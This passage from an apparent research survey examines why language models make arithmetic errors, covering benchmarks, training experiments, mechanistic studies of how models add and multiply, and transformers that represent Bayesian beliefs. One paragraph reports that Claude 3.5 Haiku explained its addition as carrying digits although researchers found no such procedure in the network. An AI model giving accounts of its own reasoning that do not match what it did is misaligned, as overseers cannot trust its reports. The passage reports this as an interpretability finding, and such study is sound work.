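| 16 | 63% | 63% |
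| 32 | 22% | 40% |
| 64 | 6% | 16% |

When errors come from accumulated noise, a model is almost perfect on short problems and gets worse quickly as problems get longer, whereas independent errors already reduce accuracy considerably on short problems.

The formula fitted almost every combination of task and model, but it overestimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on short lists and failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. The best fit in that case had a q of 0.24, which makes no sense as a number of directions. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told the model which procedure to follow, the formula fitted again.

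A good fit is only modest evidence for the explanation, though, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can match many kinds of gradual decline. Raju and Netrapalli report that another version, in which the noise grows with the square root of the length, fits about equally well. They prefer the first version because its values of q are easier to interpret, and they say they chose the bell curve for simplicity.

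Both laws can be right because they describe different things. Raju and Netrapalli looked at how accuracy changes with length and counted every kind of error. Bie and colleagues held the number of close carries fixed, which roughly fixes the length, and looked only at slipped carries. p could be the same at every close carry within a 75-digit sum and still be higher than in a 20-digit sum, as we would expect if noise accumulates.

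Researchers disagree about whether errors within one answer are independent. Raju and Netrapalli expect errors at different steps to be correlated, because a network that misreads a token early keeps misreading it. Bie and colleagues treat the chance of an error at each close carry as independent of the others. They recorded only the first error in each answer, so their data can't show whether one error makes another more likely.

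Tasks can also be compared by their fitted values of r. The noise typically reaches the threshold at a length of 1/√r, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 55% to 75% at that length, depending on q.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 7,869 by a longer number | 7 digits | 8 digits | 11 digits |
| Plain addition | 16 digits | 16 digits | no fit |
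| Reversing a list | 61 items | 66 items | 141 items |
| Chain of small calculations | 102 steps | 45 steps | 132 steps |

Of these tasks, the chain of small calculations is the most like belief tracking, since every step multiplies and adds, starting from the previous result. The models were reliable for dozens of steps in the chain, but only up to about ten digits in multiplication. Counted in elementary steps, however, the two tasks seem to fail at roughly similar lengths, because multiplying a four-digit number by a ten-digit one takes forty single-digit products and many additions. This supports Raju and Netrapalli's view that long runs of easy steps are hard for these models whatever the subject.

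A wrong value in the chain usually makes the final result wrong, and the marking gave no credit for close answers. Under the same rule, a belief that was off by 0.01 would have counted as a failure.

### Wrong answers of the right size

Near misses are common in arithmetic too. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) asked three older open models to multiply without writing out intermediate steps. They ran each model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and averaged the probability it assigned to the correct digit. For products of two five-digit numbers, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 assigned an average probability of 0.86 to the correct first digit but only 0.13 to the correct last digit.

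On paper, the last digit of a product is easier to find than the first, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The first digit can depend on all their digits. For instance, 316 × 316 is 99,856, but 317 × 317 is 100,489. Such cases are unusual, and a rough estimate is normally enough. Rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which has the same first digit as the exact answer, 232,064. Gambardella and colleagues think it likely that the models do something similar internally.

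When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits of the answer, the probability of the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43. The last digit doesn't depend on the others, so a model that followed the usual method would gain nothing from seeing them. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model can detect that its answer has gone wrong and then keeps making errors. If so, errors within an answer are not independent. Part of the gain may also have a simpler cause, which is that the earlier digits show the model how long the answer should be. In one of the paper's examples, the models' most likely choice in place of the last digit was to end the number.

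These models were weakest at the digits that matter least for a belief. An observer who needs a probability to two digits can use a calculation that gets only the leading digits right. The experiment covered only multiplication in small models from 2023, but it shows that scoring only exact answers as correct can greatly understate how well a model estimates.

### Irrational numbers

No finite answer to Elliott Clark's challenge with e and pi is exact, so a test has to set a tolerance. A stricter tolerance makes the test harder.

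To find the square root of 2, for example, Newton's method starts from a guess x and replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. If the guess is 1.5, then 2/x is 1.3333 and the average is 1.4167. The true value is 1.41421…, so this step reduces the error from 0.086 to 0.0025. Another step gives 1.414216, with an error of about 0.000002. Each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits, and five steps from 1.5 are enough for thirty digits.

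The method also repairs early mistakes. If someone writes 1.42 instead of 1.4167 after the first step, the next step gives 1.414225, which is still correct to four decimal places. A mistake in the last step stays in the answer, though, and for a thirty-digit answer that step includes a thirty-digit division. Finding a root to a few digits is therefore like tracking a belief in a changing world, where old errors fade, but finding many digits requires exact arithmetic, as does multiplying by pi to thirty digits.

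Tests that use irrational numbers can be misleading because a model may recall the digits from memory. The first digits of pi, for example, appear on many web pages. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports that a sequence-predicting model reading the binary digits of pi had a loss of one bit per digit throughout, the same as random guessing. A rule generates the digits, but a model can't infer it from any stretch of them. A model that gives the digits correctly must therefore have memorised them, computed them or looked them up.

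Language models seem not to have memorized the digits of pi that people rarely quote. In February 2025, 張 asked eight chatbots where the sequence 1026 appears in pi (*Large Language Models Cannot Tame Pi*). Seven gave seven different positions, and the eighth gave none. No chatbot named position 14,678, where a search site put the first occurrence. This is weak evidence about arithmetic because it comes from one person's question and some of the chatbots tried to run code.

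In the spring of 2023, *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues) introduced a more systematic test, MATH 401, which contains 401 expressions. One group of 25 adds, subtracts or multiplies with pi or e, and includes e + π = 5.8598. Other groups contain logarithms, trigonometric functions, and powers of decimal numbers, such as 2.242 to the power 3.7342. The test has no separate group for square roots. An answer counts as correct if it differs from the true value by less than 0.001.

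GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT available at the time did far better than the other models. The scores below are for prompts that told both models to act as an accurate calculator and work to four decimal places.

| Type of problem | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sums and products with pi or e | 100% | 84% |
| Logarithms | 76% | 56% |
| Trigonometric functions | 68% | 44% |
| Powers | 50% | 50% |

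Wording made a large difference. Without the instruction, ChatGPT scored only 64% on the problems with pi or e, partly because it could not reliably tell whether e meant the constant or a variable. Both models scored 50% on powers because they got every power of a whole number right and every power of a decimal wrong. For 5.5507 to the power 2.0434, ChatGPT gave 10.3, but the correct answer is 33.2. It may have multiplied the two numbers instead, since their product, 11.3, is close to its answer.

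The scoring rule also made some problems much harder than others, because the tolerance was 0.001 whatever the size of the answer. An answer near 6 needed four correct digits, while one in the thousands needed seven. A model could therefore fail on decimal powers and still estimate them fairly well. ChatGPT's answer to 71,786 × 21,638 was likewise only about 0.1% too low, with the right digits at the beginning and end.

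Rounding errors were still common in late 2025, when a company that makes online calculators tested five chatbots, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 practical problems from fields such as finance, physics and health. The chatbots got between 45% and 63% right, judged against the company's own calculators. The company attributed 35% of the errors to rounding and 33% to mistakes in calculation. It has a commercial interest in chatbots scoring poorly. Word problems also require a model to choose the right formula, so the overall scores do not measure arithmetic alone.

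Models computing long decimal expansions can also fail by getting stuck in a cycle of repeated digits. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to make models repeat themselves. In 300 of them, the model must compute square roots, long divisions or roots by Newton's method to as many as 500 decimal places, writing out every step. The paper reports how often a model became stuck in a cycle of digits more than 500 tokens long, but not how many digits were correct.

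With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 got stuck in this way on 4.4% of the 700 problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5%. The small open model Phi-4-reasoning-plus had the highest rate, 30%. Since the other 400 problems are puzzles, most of these cycles probably occurred on the arithmetic problems. If all of them did, the rates for arithmetic would be more than twice as high.

A model that repeats a cycle of digits may still be writing correct ones. The decimals of a fraction such as 1/7 eventually repeat, so the model's only error may be failing to stop. The decimals of an irrational root never settle into a cycle, so a model that loops there must have written wrong digits. According to Duan and colleagues, these loops persist because once the recent tokens are repeated digits, the model attends mostly to them and produces more of the same.

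None of these tests shows how many digits of a root or a multiple of pi a current model can compute correctly without tools. The best recent evidence is indirect and comes from tests of whole-number multiplication.

### Arithmetic in late 2026

*LLM Mental Math* (2025) informally compares models on seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, with five attempts at each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 were right on all 35 attempts. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

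As of May 2025, no model had solved the nine-digit problem, but the grading program had rounded the correct product, so it may have marked a right answer wrong. Nobody reran the older models. Seven fixed problems are also a small sample, and web pages may well contain the product of such conspicuous numbers.

A larger test followed on 31 October 2026. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) compared ten language models with a small model trained to do arithmetic column by column. The test used 220 random problems, 20 at each of eleven lengths. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Mohsenvand fixed the problems and the scoring rule in advance. The leading models ran with high reasoning effort and could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, including hidden working. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 at four of the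 lengths, and the total.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 20 digits | Total out of 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |

The top three models got every product right, as well as every sum of up to 100 digits, the longest that Bie and colleagues tested. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better models, because the test conditions also changed. Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer and did not report how much hidden working the models did, whereas Mohsenvand gave the models ample room for it. Neither study shows how well the models of late 2026 add when they have to answer immediately.

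Many of the remaining failures occurred because the model ran out of tokens, including eight of Gemini 4 Argon's eleven failures at 1,000 digits and 17 of DeepSeek's 18. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made seven errors between them, all in complete answers that were well within the token limit and looked just like correct ones.

Those seven answers differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits. A slipped carry usually changes only one or a few digits, so an answer with hundreds of wrong digits probably involved a misalignment or a lost digit. GPT-6.1 Sol's 40 sums of 300 and 1,000 digits contained about 5,000 close carries. Even if all three of its errors were slipped carries, it failed at only about one close carry in 1,600. At a failure rate of one in a hundred, it would have got only about 15% of the 1,000-digit sums right, but it got 19 out of 20.

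The first premise of the inference from arithmetic to beliefs was that language models make systematic errors on long numbers. The strongest models, when given room to work through a problem, now make such errors only on numbers with hundreds of digits, while a belief update needs two or three. Weaker models still make them on much shorter numbers. The 2026 tests do not settle whether strong models make them when they answer immediately.

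If a model correctly computes all 120 products in a sample, its true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Mohsenvand also proves that when a model reads its own earlier working, no finite set of tests can guarantee exact answers at every length.

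## Why trained models get arithmetic wrong

The theorems on circuits imply that some setting of a transformer's weights multiplies four-digit numbers correctly. When a trained network gets such products wrong, training has failed to find such a setting. The cause could be the architecture, the objective of predicting the next token, the training data, or how numbers are written in the text. Commercial chatbots differ in all four, so researchers train small networks from scratch and change one thing at a time.

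### A network that never learns the middle digits

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication*, which Elliott Clark cited through a University of Chicago article, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. They used 80,800 training problems, about one in a thousand of all possible ones. The training text gave only the problem and the answer, with the digits reversed so that the units came first. The network got about 1% of products exactly right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. More passes through the data did not help, and a twelve-layer network did no better.

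A second two-layer network got all 1,000 test problems right. Bai and colleagues had started its training on the same problems with written working. For 12 × 34, the working gives 48 (12 × 4), 360 (12 × 30) and the total, 408. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained and the network had to do the working internally.

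The middle digits of a product are the hard ones. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them a_0, a_1 and so on for one factor and b_0, b_1 and so on for the other. Each column k of the product then has a running total t_k:

t_k = (the sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k) + (t_{k−1} ÷ 10, dropping the remainder)

The answer's digit in that column is the last digit of t_k. For 12 × 34, t_0 is 2 × 4 = 8, t_1 is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, and t_2 is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, including the carried 1. The answer's digits from right to left are 8, 0 and 4. In a product of four-digit numbers, the digit in column 3 depends directly on four products of single digits and, through the carry, on six more, so it depends on all eight digits of the problem. The researchers blame these long-range dependencies for the failure.

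The successful network stores small products and retrieves them later. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which can attend to different positions at the same time. In the first layer, a head typically attends to just one digit of each factor. Its output is a weighted sum of the two digits' activations, which identifies the pair, and the network stores this output at the head's current position. When the network later produces an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For the digit in column 2, they attend to one position that stores a_2 with b_0, another that stores a_1 with b_1 and a_0 with b_2, and a third that stores the pairs that determine the carry.

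The ordinary network shows no such structure. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a problem, the middle digits of the network's answer did not respond as they should. They also trained probes, simple models that read a quantity out of a network's activations. The probes recovered the running totals much more accurately from the successful network than from the ordinary one. During training, the ordinary network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the digit in column 2. It never learned columns 3 to 6.

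To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two heads in the ordinary network's second layer. During training, they penalised errors in the readout's prediction of the running total, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong tokens. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written working. They conclude that gradient descent with a next-token objective does not encourage transformers to learn the right long-range dependencies. Their remedy works only for multiplication, but they expect more general ones.

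The experiment does not support blaming the objective alone. The network trained on text whose working was removed in stages also learned by predicting the next token, and differed from the ordinary network only in its text. By the last stage, both networks had the same text, yet the first kept its solution. The objective therefore rewards the right weights once a network has them, but training from a random start fails to find them.

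### Spaces between the digits

Changing the format can also make that search succeed. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer networks on a million four-digit multiplications, again with no written working. They wrote the highest digit first and made sure that problems with many carries were well represented. A network that read the numbers in the usual way got 1% of products right. When they put a space between every two digits, three networks with different random starts got 89%, 80% and 78%.

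| Training text | Training objective | Products exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and answer (Bai and colleagues) | Next token | About 1% |
| Problem, answer and gradually deleted working (Bai and colleagues) | Next token | 100% |
| Problem and answer (Bai and colleagues) | Next token and running total | 99% |
| Problem and answer (Satariyan and colleagues) | Next token | 1% |
| Problem and answer with spaces between digits (Satariyan and colleagues) | Next token | 78% to 89% |

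Satariyan and colleagues suggest that each space gives the network a position where it only has to work out the next digit. Without spaces, the activations at a digit have to both represent that digit and predict the next one.

In the activations at a given space, problems with different carries lie around a ring, and the angle gives the size of the carry, which can be as large as 30. To check whether the network uses this information, Satariyan and colleagues copied the activations at one space from one problem into another with the same column sum but a different carry. In 84% of cases, doing this after the fifth layer for column 3 changed the answer to the digit implied by the other carry. Because the column sums matched, the test doesn't show whether the space holds the carry itself or the column's total including the carry. The network's remaining errors were mostly in the middle digits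 and almost always off by one.

These results weaken the claim that the objective causes the errors, because changing the format raised accuracy without any change to the objective. They do not show why the spaces help. Spaces also give the network more positions at which to compute before each digit, and they may make columns easier to line up. Satariyan and colleagues leave these explanations for future work. They trained only one network without spaces, though its 1% accuracy matches the earlier result.

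### The order in which networks learn digits

A person adding several numbers starts with the units, because carries move from right to left. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer networks to add four numbers of up to three digits and tracked their accuracy on each digit of the sum. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units last. Writing the answer in reverse, with the units first, did not change this order and slowed learning.

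Zhao and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the training data. If one of the four numbers has a high hundreds digit, the sum is more likely to have a high thousands digit, so a network can reduce its loss by using that digit alone. But if one number ends in 7 and the other three end in random digits, every last digit of the sum is still equally likely, so using the 7 alone doesn't reduce the loss.

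Once the carry is known, a single digit can narrow down the units digit of the sum. If the four digits in the units column produce no carry, they add up to at most 9, so a sum that includes a 7 must be 7, 8 or 9. A network that already represents the carry, because the carry helps with the higher digits, can therefore start to learn the units digit from single digits.

Two experiments support this account. Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of every answer in the training data with a random digit from 0 to 3. The lower digits were still correct, but the network had not learned them after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The random digits might have disrupted training, so the researchers ran a second experiment with the correct digits, leaving the thousands digit out of the loss. The network still got about 90% of the lower digits wrong, as it would by guessing.

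Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found the opposite order. Their one-layer network added two five-digit numbers. It learned the units first and was slowest to learn carries that pass through several columns. The number of addends may explain the difference, because the last digit of the sum depends on only two digits in their task but on four in Zhao's. The networks also differed in size, and neither group tested the other's setting.

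In multiplication, the outer digits are easiest across the studies. Satariyan and colleagues' networks learned from the outer digits inward, as did Bai and colleagues' ordinary network before it got stuck. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng attributes this pattern to shortcuts, arguing that models first learn to predict digits from very few input tokens, then add patterns that involve more tokens, and never learn the multiplication algorithm. That last claim does not hold for every network, since Satariyan and colleagues' networks track and use a carry.

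### How pretrained models add

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where sums are rare and often implicit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 in a single forward pass. It uses two parallel paths. One adds "about 36" and "about 60" to get about 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's last digit, 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

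In this scheme the rough path does not have to be very accurate, because any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95. If the estimate were 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten. If the estimate were in that range but the other path gave a last digit of 6, the answer would be 96. A network adds up evidence for every possible answer rather than picking the nearest number, but the errors should look similar.

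When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the units and carrying the 1, but they found no such procedure in the network. Their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it could have missed something, but they confirmed parts of their account by intervening on the network. The same "6 plus 9" component is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helps the model predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Training on next-token prediction can therefore reward addition even in text that contains no sums.

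In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe a larger collection of such partial rules in four open models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). They examined how neurons, the individual units inside a layer, respond to problems such as 226 − 68. One neuron in the smaller Llama model responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to different features, such as an even first number. No single rule is enough to produce 158, but together they make it the most likely answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, account for most of the model's arithmetic.

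To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that follow a particular rule. Accuracy on the problems to which the rule applies fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other problems. They also looked at why the model got some problems wrong, and found that the rules that applied gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, although the model had no fewer rules for these problems.

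Such rules can work very well on short numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller Llama model got only 0.24% of additions of two numbers below 500 wrong. But a rule about results between 150 and 180 is useless for forty-digit numbers, which a model has to process as many tokens. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. They studied only numbers that fit in one token, and they say models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

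### Circles, lines and digits

The two paths in the 36 + 59 example correspond to two ways of representing a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the activations for a number from 0 to 99, the value along one direction grows with the number's size. Other directions form circles on which the number's position repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole representation a generalised helix.

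The circle that repeats every 10 represents a number's last digit. A number ending in 6 lies six tenths of the way round, and one ending in 9 lies nine tenths. Adding the two gives one and a half turns, which ends halfway round, at the position for 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for a number with values calculated from the fitted helix, and GPT-J could still use them to get the right answer. They could not identify exactly how the network combines two helices into the helix for the sum.

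They also showed that a straight line alone is too imprecise for addition. A line fits GPT-J's representation of the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997 and a typical error of about 1.6. Adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the exact answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. An error of 1.6 makes a sum wrong, but it would matter little for a degree of belief measured on a scale of 100.

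When GPT-J gave a wrong answer, it was exactly ten too low in 46% of cases and exactly ten too high in another 28%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the scores GPT-J gives to possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten, so numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also score highly. In the two-path scheme, this kind of error occurs when the last digit is right but the rough estimate is too far off. Failures to carry do not seem to explain the answers that were ten too low, because they found that these did not come mainly from problems whose units digits sum to 10 or more.

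Researchers disagree about whether the model follows an algorithm or a collection of rules. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular representations as only part of the mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single method but allow that a model may use others too. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since a neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 can be described as either following a rule or reading the period-10 circle. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* gives evidence for a shared method, as Llama 3.1 8B seems to use the same addition mechanism for several tasks. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result to February.

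*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) found that the other digits are also represented on circles. Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit of numbers up to 2,000. Together, the probes recovered every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A single circular probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. They then tried to change only one digit by 5 in Llama's internal representation of a number. The model's output changed exactly as intended in only 10% to 15% of cases, though it came close in about half. The model therefore uses these digit representations, but probably has other representations of numbers as well.

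Representing digits separately protects against small errors. If a model stored 120 as a single value, 1% noise could turn it into 121. When each digit has its own circle, the same noise is too small to turn any digit into its neighbour. But when an error does occur, it can be large. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100.

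This qualifies the earlier finding that models often get the leading digits of a product right. A model that writes down a belief of 0.56 and then calculates with it could end up with 0.26 as easily as with 0.55. The danger applies to beliefs that a model handles as written numbers, since a belief that exists only in the activations need not have digits.

### Correct answers that do not reach the output

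Kadlčík and colleagues showed that early attempts to read numbers out of activations had low accuracy because of the probes used. The low accuracy had suggested that models represent numbers too vaguely for exact arithmetic. Their own probe, based on sine waves, read numbers from 0 to 999 in the embeddings, the lists of activations with which each token enters the first layer. In nearly all of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they examined, it almost perfectly recovered numbers that were not in its training data.

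They then checked how many of each model's errors involved the few numbers that the probe misread. The share ranged from none to 41%, depending on the model and the operation. In the smallest Llama model, they adjusted the embeddings of four misread numbers to fit the general pattern, which cut the error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. Poor representations thus cause some mistakes, but most have another source. OLMo 2 32B's number embeddings hardly follow the wave pattern, yet the model got more than 99% of the test problems right, so accurate arithmetic does not depend on this representation.

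A model can also give a wrong answer while its activations contain information about the right one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, collected 800 three-digit additions that Gemma 2 2B had attempted, getting about half of them wrong. They trained one probe to read the first digit of the model's answer from its activations and another to read the first digit of the correct answer. Both probes were right more than 90% of the time. Since the model failed on about half of the problems, the second probe must have been right on at least about 80% of those.

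The probe might have worked out the sum itself from the two numbers. Sun and colleagues tested this at an early layer, where probes could already read most digits of both numbers with at least 95% accuracy. Probes could read the correct sum only much later in the network, so the network must do at least part of the addition. The researchers think the probe is more likely to be sharpening partial, noisy information that the network's final step fails to use fully, rather than reading a clean copy of the right answer.

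Detectors that treat disagreement between the two probes as a sign of error told right answers from wrong ones with more than 90% accuracy. The same probes were more than 80% accurate on the steps of word problems that the model solved with written working. Sun and colleagues used them to choose steps for the model to try again, which corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and spoiled none of the right ones. Detecting an error is therefore much easier than repairing it. The probe results also mean that a wrong stated probability does not prove that the model's internal one is wrong.

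### What next-token training rewards

The strong form of the second premise is that arithmetic errors come from a general limit of next-token prediction. The training experiments contradict this, because networks trained only on that objective learned four-digit multiplication. The experiments do not show whether such training can produce a method that works for numbers of any length, or whether the errors of large chatbots have the same cause as those in the experiments. The successful networks were small, were trained only on multiplication and handled only one size of problem.

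Arithmetic can be hard to learn when a partly correct computation does not reduce the loss, a difficulty that also arises in other tasks. For example, the last digit of a sum of four random numbers has ten equally likely values, so a network that guesses has an average loss of 2.30 (using natural logarithms). The loss is still 2.30 if the network learns to use one, two or even three of the four units digits. It can fall to zero, but only when the network combines all four. Gradient descent follows small improvements, and it has none to follow here unless something else, such as a carry or written working, provides a first step.

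Many beliefs about hidden states can improve gradually as a network uses more past signals, even if it never uses the whole record. In the two-state process of the first section, a predictor that ignores all past signals has a loss of 0.693. Using only the latest signal lowers the loss to 0.651, and using the latest two lowers it to 0.638. Training should therefore find this computation more easily than one that produces the middle digits of a product, although older signals reduce the loss only slightly.

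Other hidden states, like the units digit, can be lost by missing a single step. Suppose a text describes a series of random rearrangements of all five balls, and a network accounts for all but one of the rearrangements. The ball it is following is then equally likely to be in any of the five positions, so the network does no better than someone guessing without having read the text.

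## Small transformers trained on sequences with hidden states

The networks that learned four-digit multiplication were small and trained only on that task. Researchers have run the same kind of experiment on beliefs about hidden states. They choose a process with known hidden states, generate many sequences of signals from it and train a small transformer on them. The transformer receives only the signals, but the researchers know the process, so they can calculate the exact belief after each signal and compare it with the transformer's predictions or activations.

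The comparison has to use the belief carried forward to the next step. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) points out that a network's activations should match this belief because the network has not yet received the token it is about to predict. In the two-state process of the first section, the belief in state 1 after a, a, b is 0.559, which becomes 0.547 when carried forward.

### Beliefs in the activations

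Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. According to a follow-up, *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

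A belief over three states is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and at the centre all three states are equally likely. An observer who starts at the centre and sees A moves to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle near its own corner. The next token maps all three of these smaller triangles onto still smaller ones, and the process repeats with every token. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

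The network had 64 activations per position in its last layer. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these activations that best matched the three probabilities. When they plotted the results in the triangle, the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern that is not there. To check this, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one but the fractal as a whole stayed the same. The regression then placed every sequence at the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression on 20% of the data, and it did about as well on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

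In Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so a network that represented only its next prediction would seem to represent the belief too. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ, and then starts again. An observer who has just seen the first bit of a group gives 0 and 1 equal chances for the next bit, whatever the first one was, but must remember the first bit to predict the third.

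This process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network's representations of each pair of beliefs were. These distances matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but those between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore represents differences between beliefs that affect only predictions of later tokens. The full pattern appeared only when the regression used the activations of all layers together.

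Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require this linear form. They also say that they showed only that their networks' activations contain the beliefs, and did not test whether the networks carry out Bayesian updates.

### What attention computes in place of the update

Bayes' rule uses the belief after one token to calculate the belief after the next. A single attention layer cannot work this way, because it has to combine all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and found that attention computes a sum:

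π + Σ_s [P(present state | token at position s) − π]

Here π is the belief before any token. Each token adds the correction that it would justify if it were the only token observed.

In the two-state process, π is 0.5 for state 1. An "a" that has just arrived raises the belief to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. The correction from that "a" shrinks to 0.24 after one step and 0.192 after two, because the state may have switched. The table compares the sum with the exact belief.

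| Signals | Sum of separate corrections | Exact belief in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, b | 0.5 + 0.192 + 0.24 − 0.3 = 0.632 | 0.559 |
| a, a, a | 0.5 + 0.192 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.232 | 0.953 |

The second sum is not a probability, so the network has to correct it. The part of the layer after attention works on each position separately and reshapes the sums into a pattern close to the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations form a different fractal straight after attention, as their formula predicts, and nearly the correct one at the output. They have not worked out exactly how this correction works.

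The formula also predicts how much attention each token should receive. A token's influence should be multiplied at every step by the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which measures how quickly the current state stops depending on earlier ones. In Mess3 this eigenvalue is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. When x is 0.15, the eigenvalue is 0.55, and the attention weights fell at about this rate, almost regardless of which tokens the sequence contained.

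When x is above 1/3, the eigenvalue is negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so an A one step ago makes A's state less likely now, while an A two steps ago makes it more likely. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should fail on such a process. It did, and adding a second head that pushes the belief in the opposite direction solved the problem.

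These successful predictions are better evidence about the method than a good fit alone. However, the account matched the activations best when tokens were only moderately informative, and it predicted the wrong direction for the initial activations at the first two positions. The analysis covered sequences of at most ten tokens. Within those limits, the networks arrived at nearly Bayesian beliefs without updating them one step at a time.

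### A new process in every sequence

A network trained on a single process can store that process's probabilities in its weights. Agarwal and colleagues prevented this by drawing a new hidden Markov model for every sequence, with five hidden states, five signals and random probabilities. Ten tokens at the start of each sequence encoded the transition and signal probabilities, so the network had to infer only the current state.

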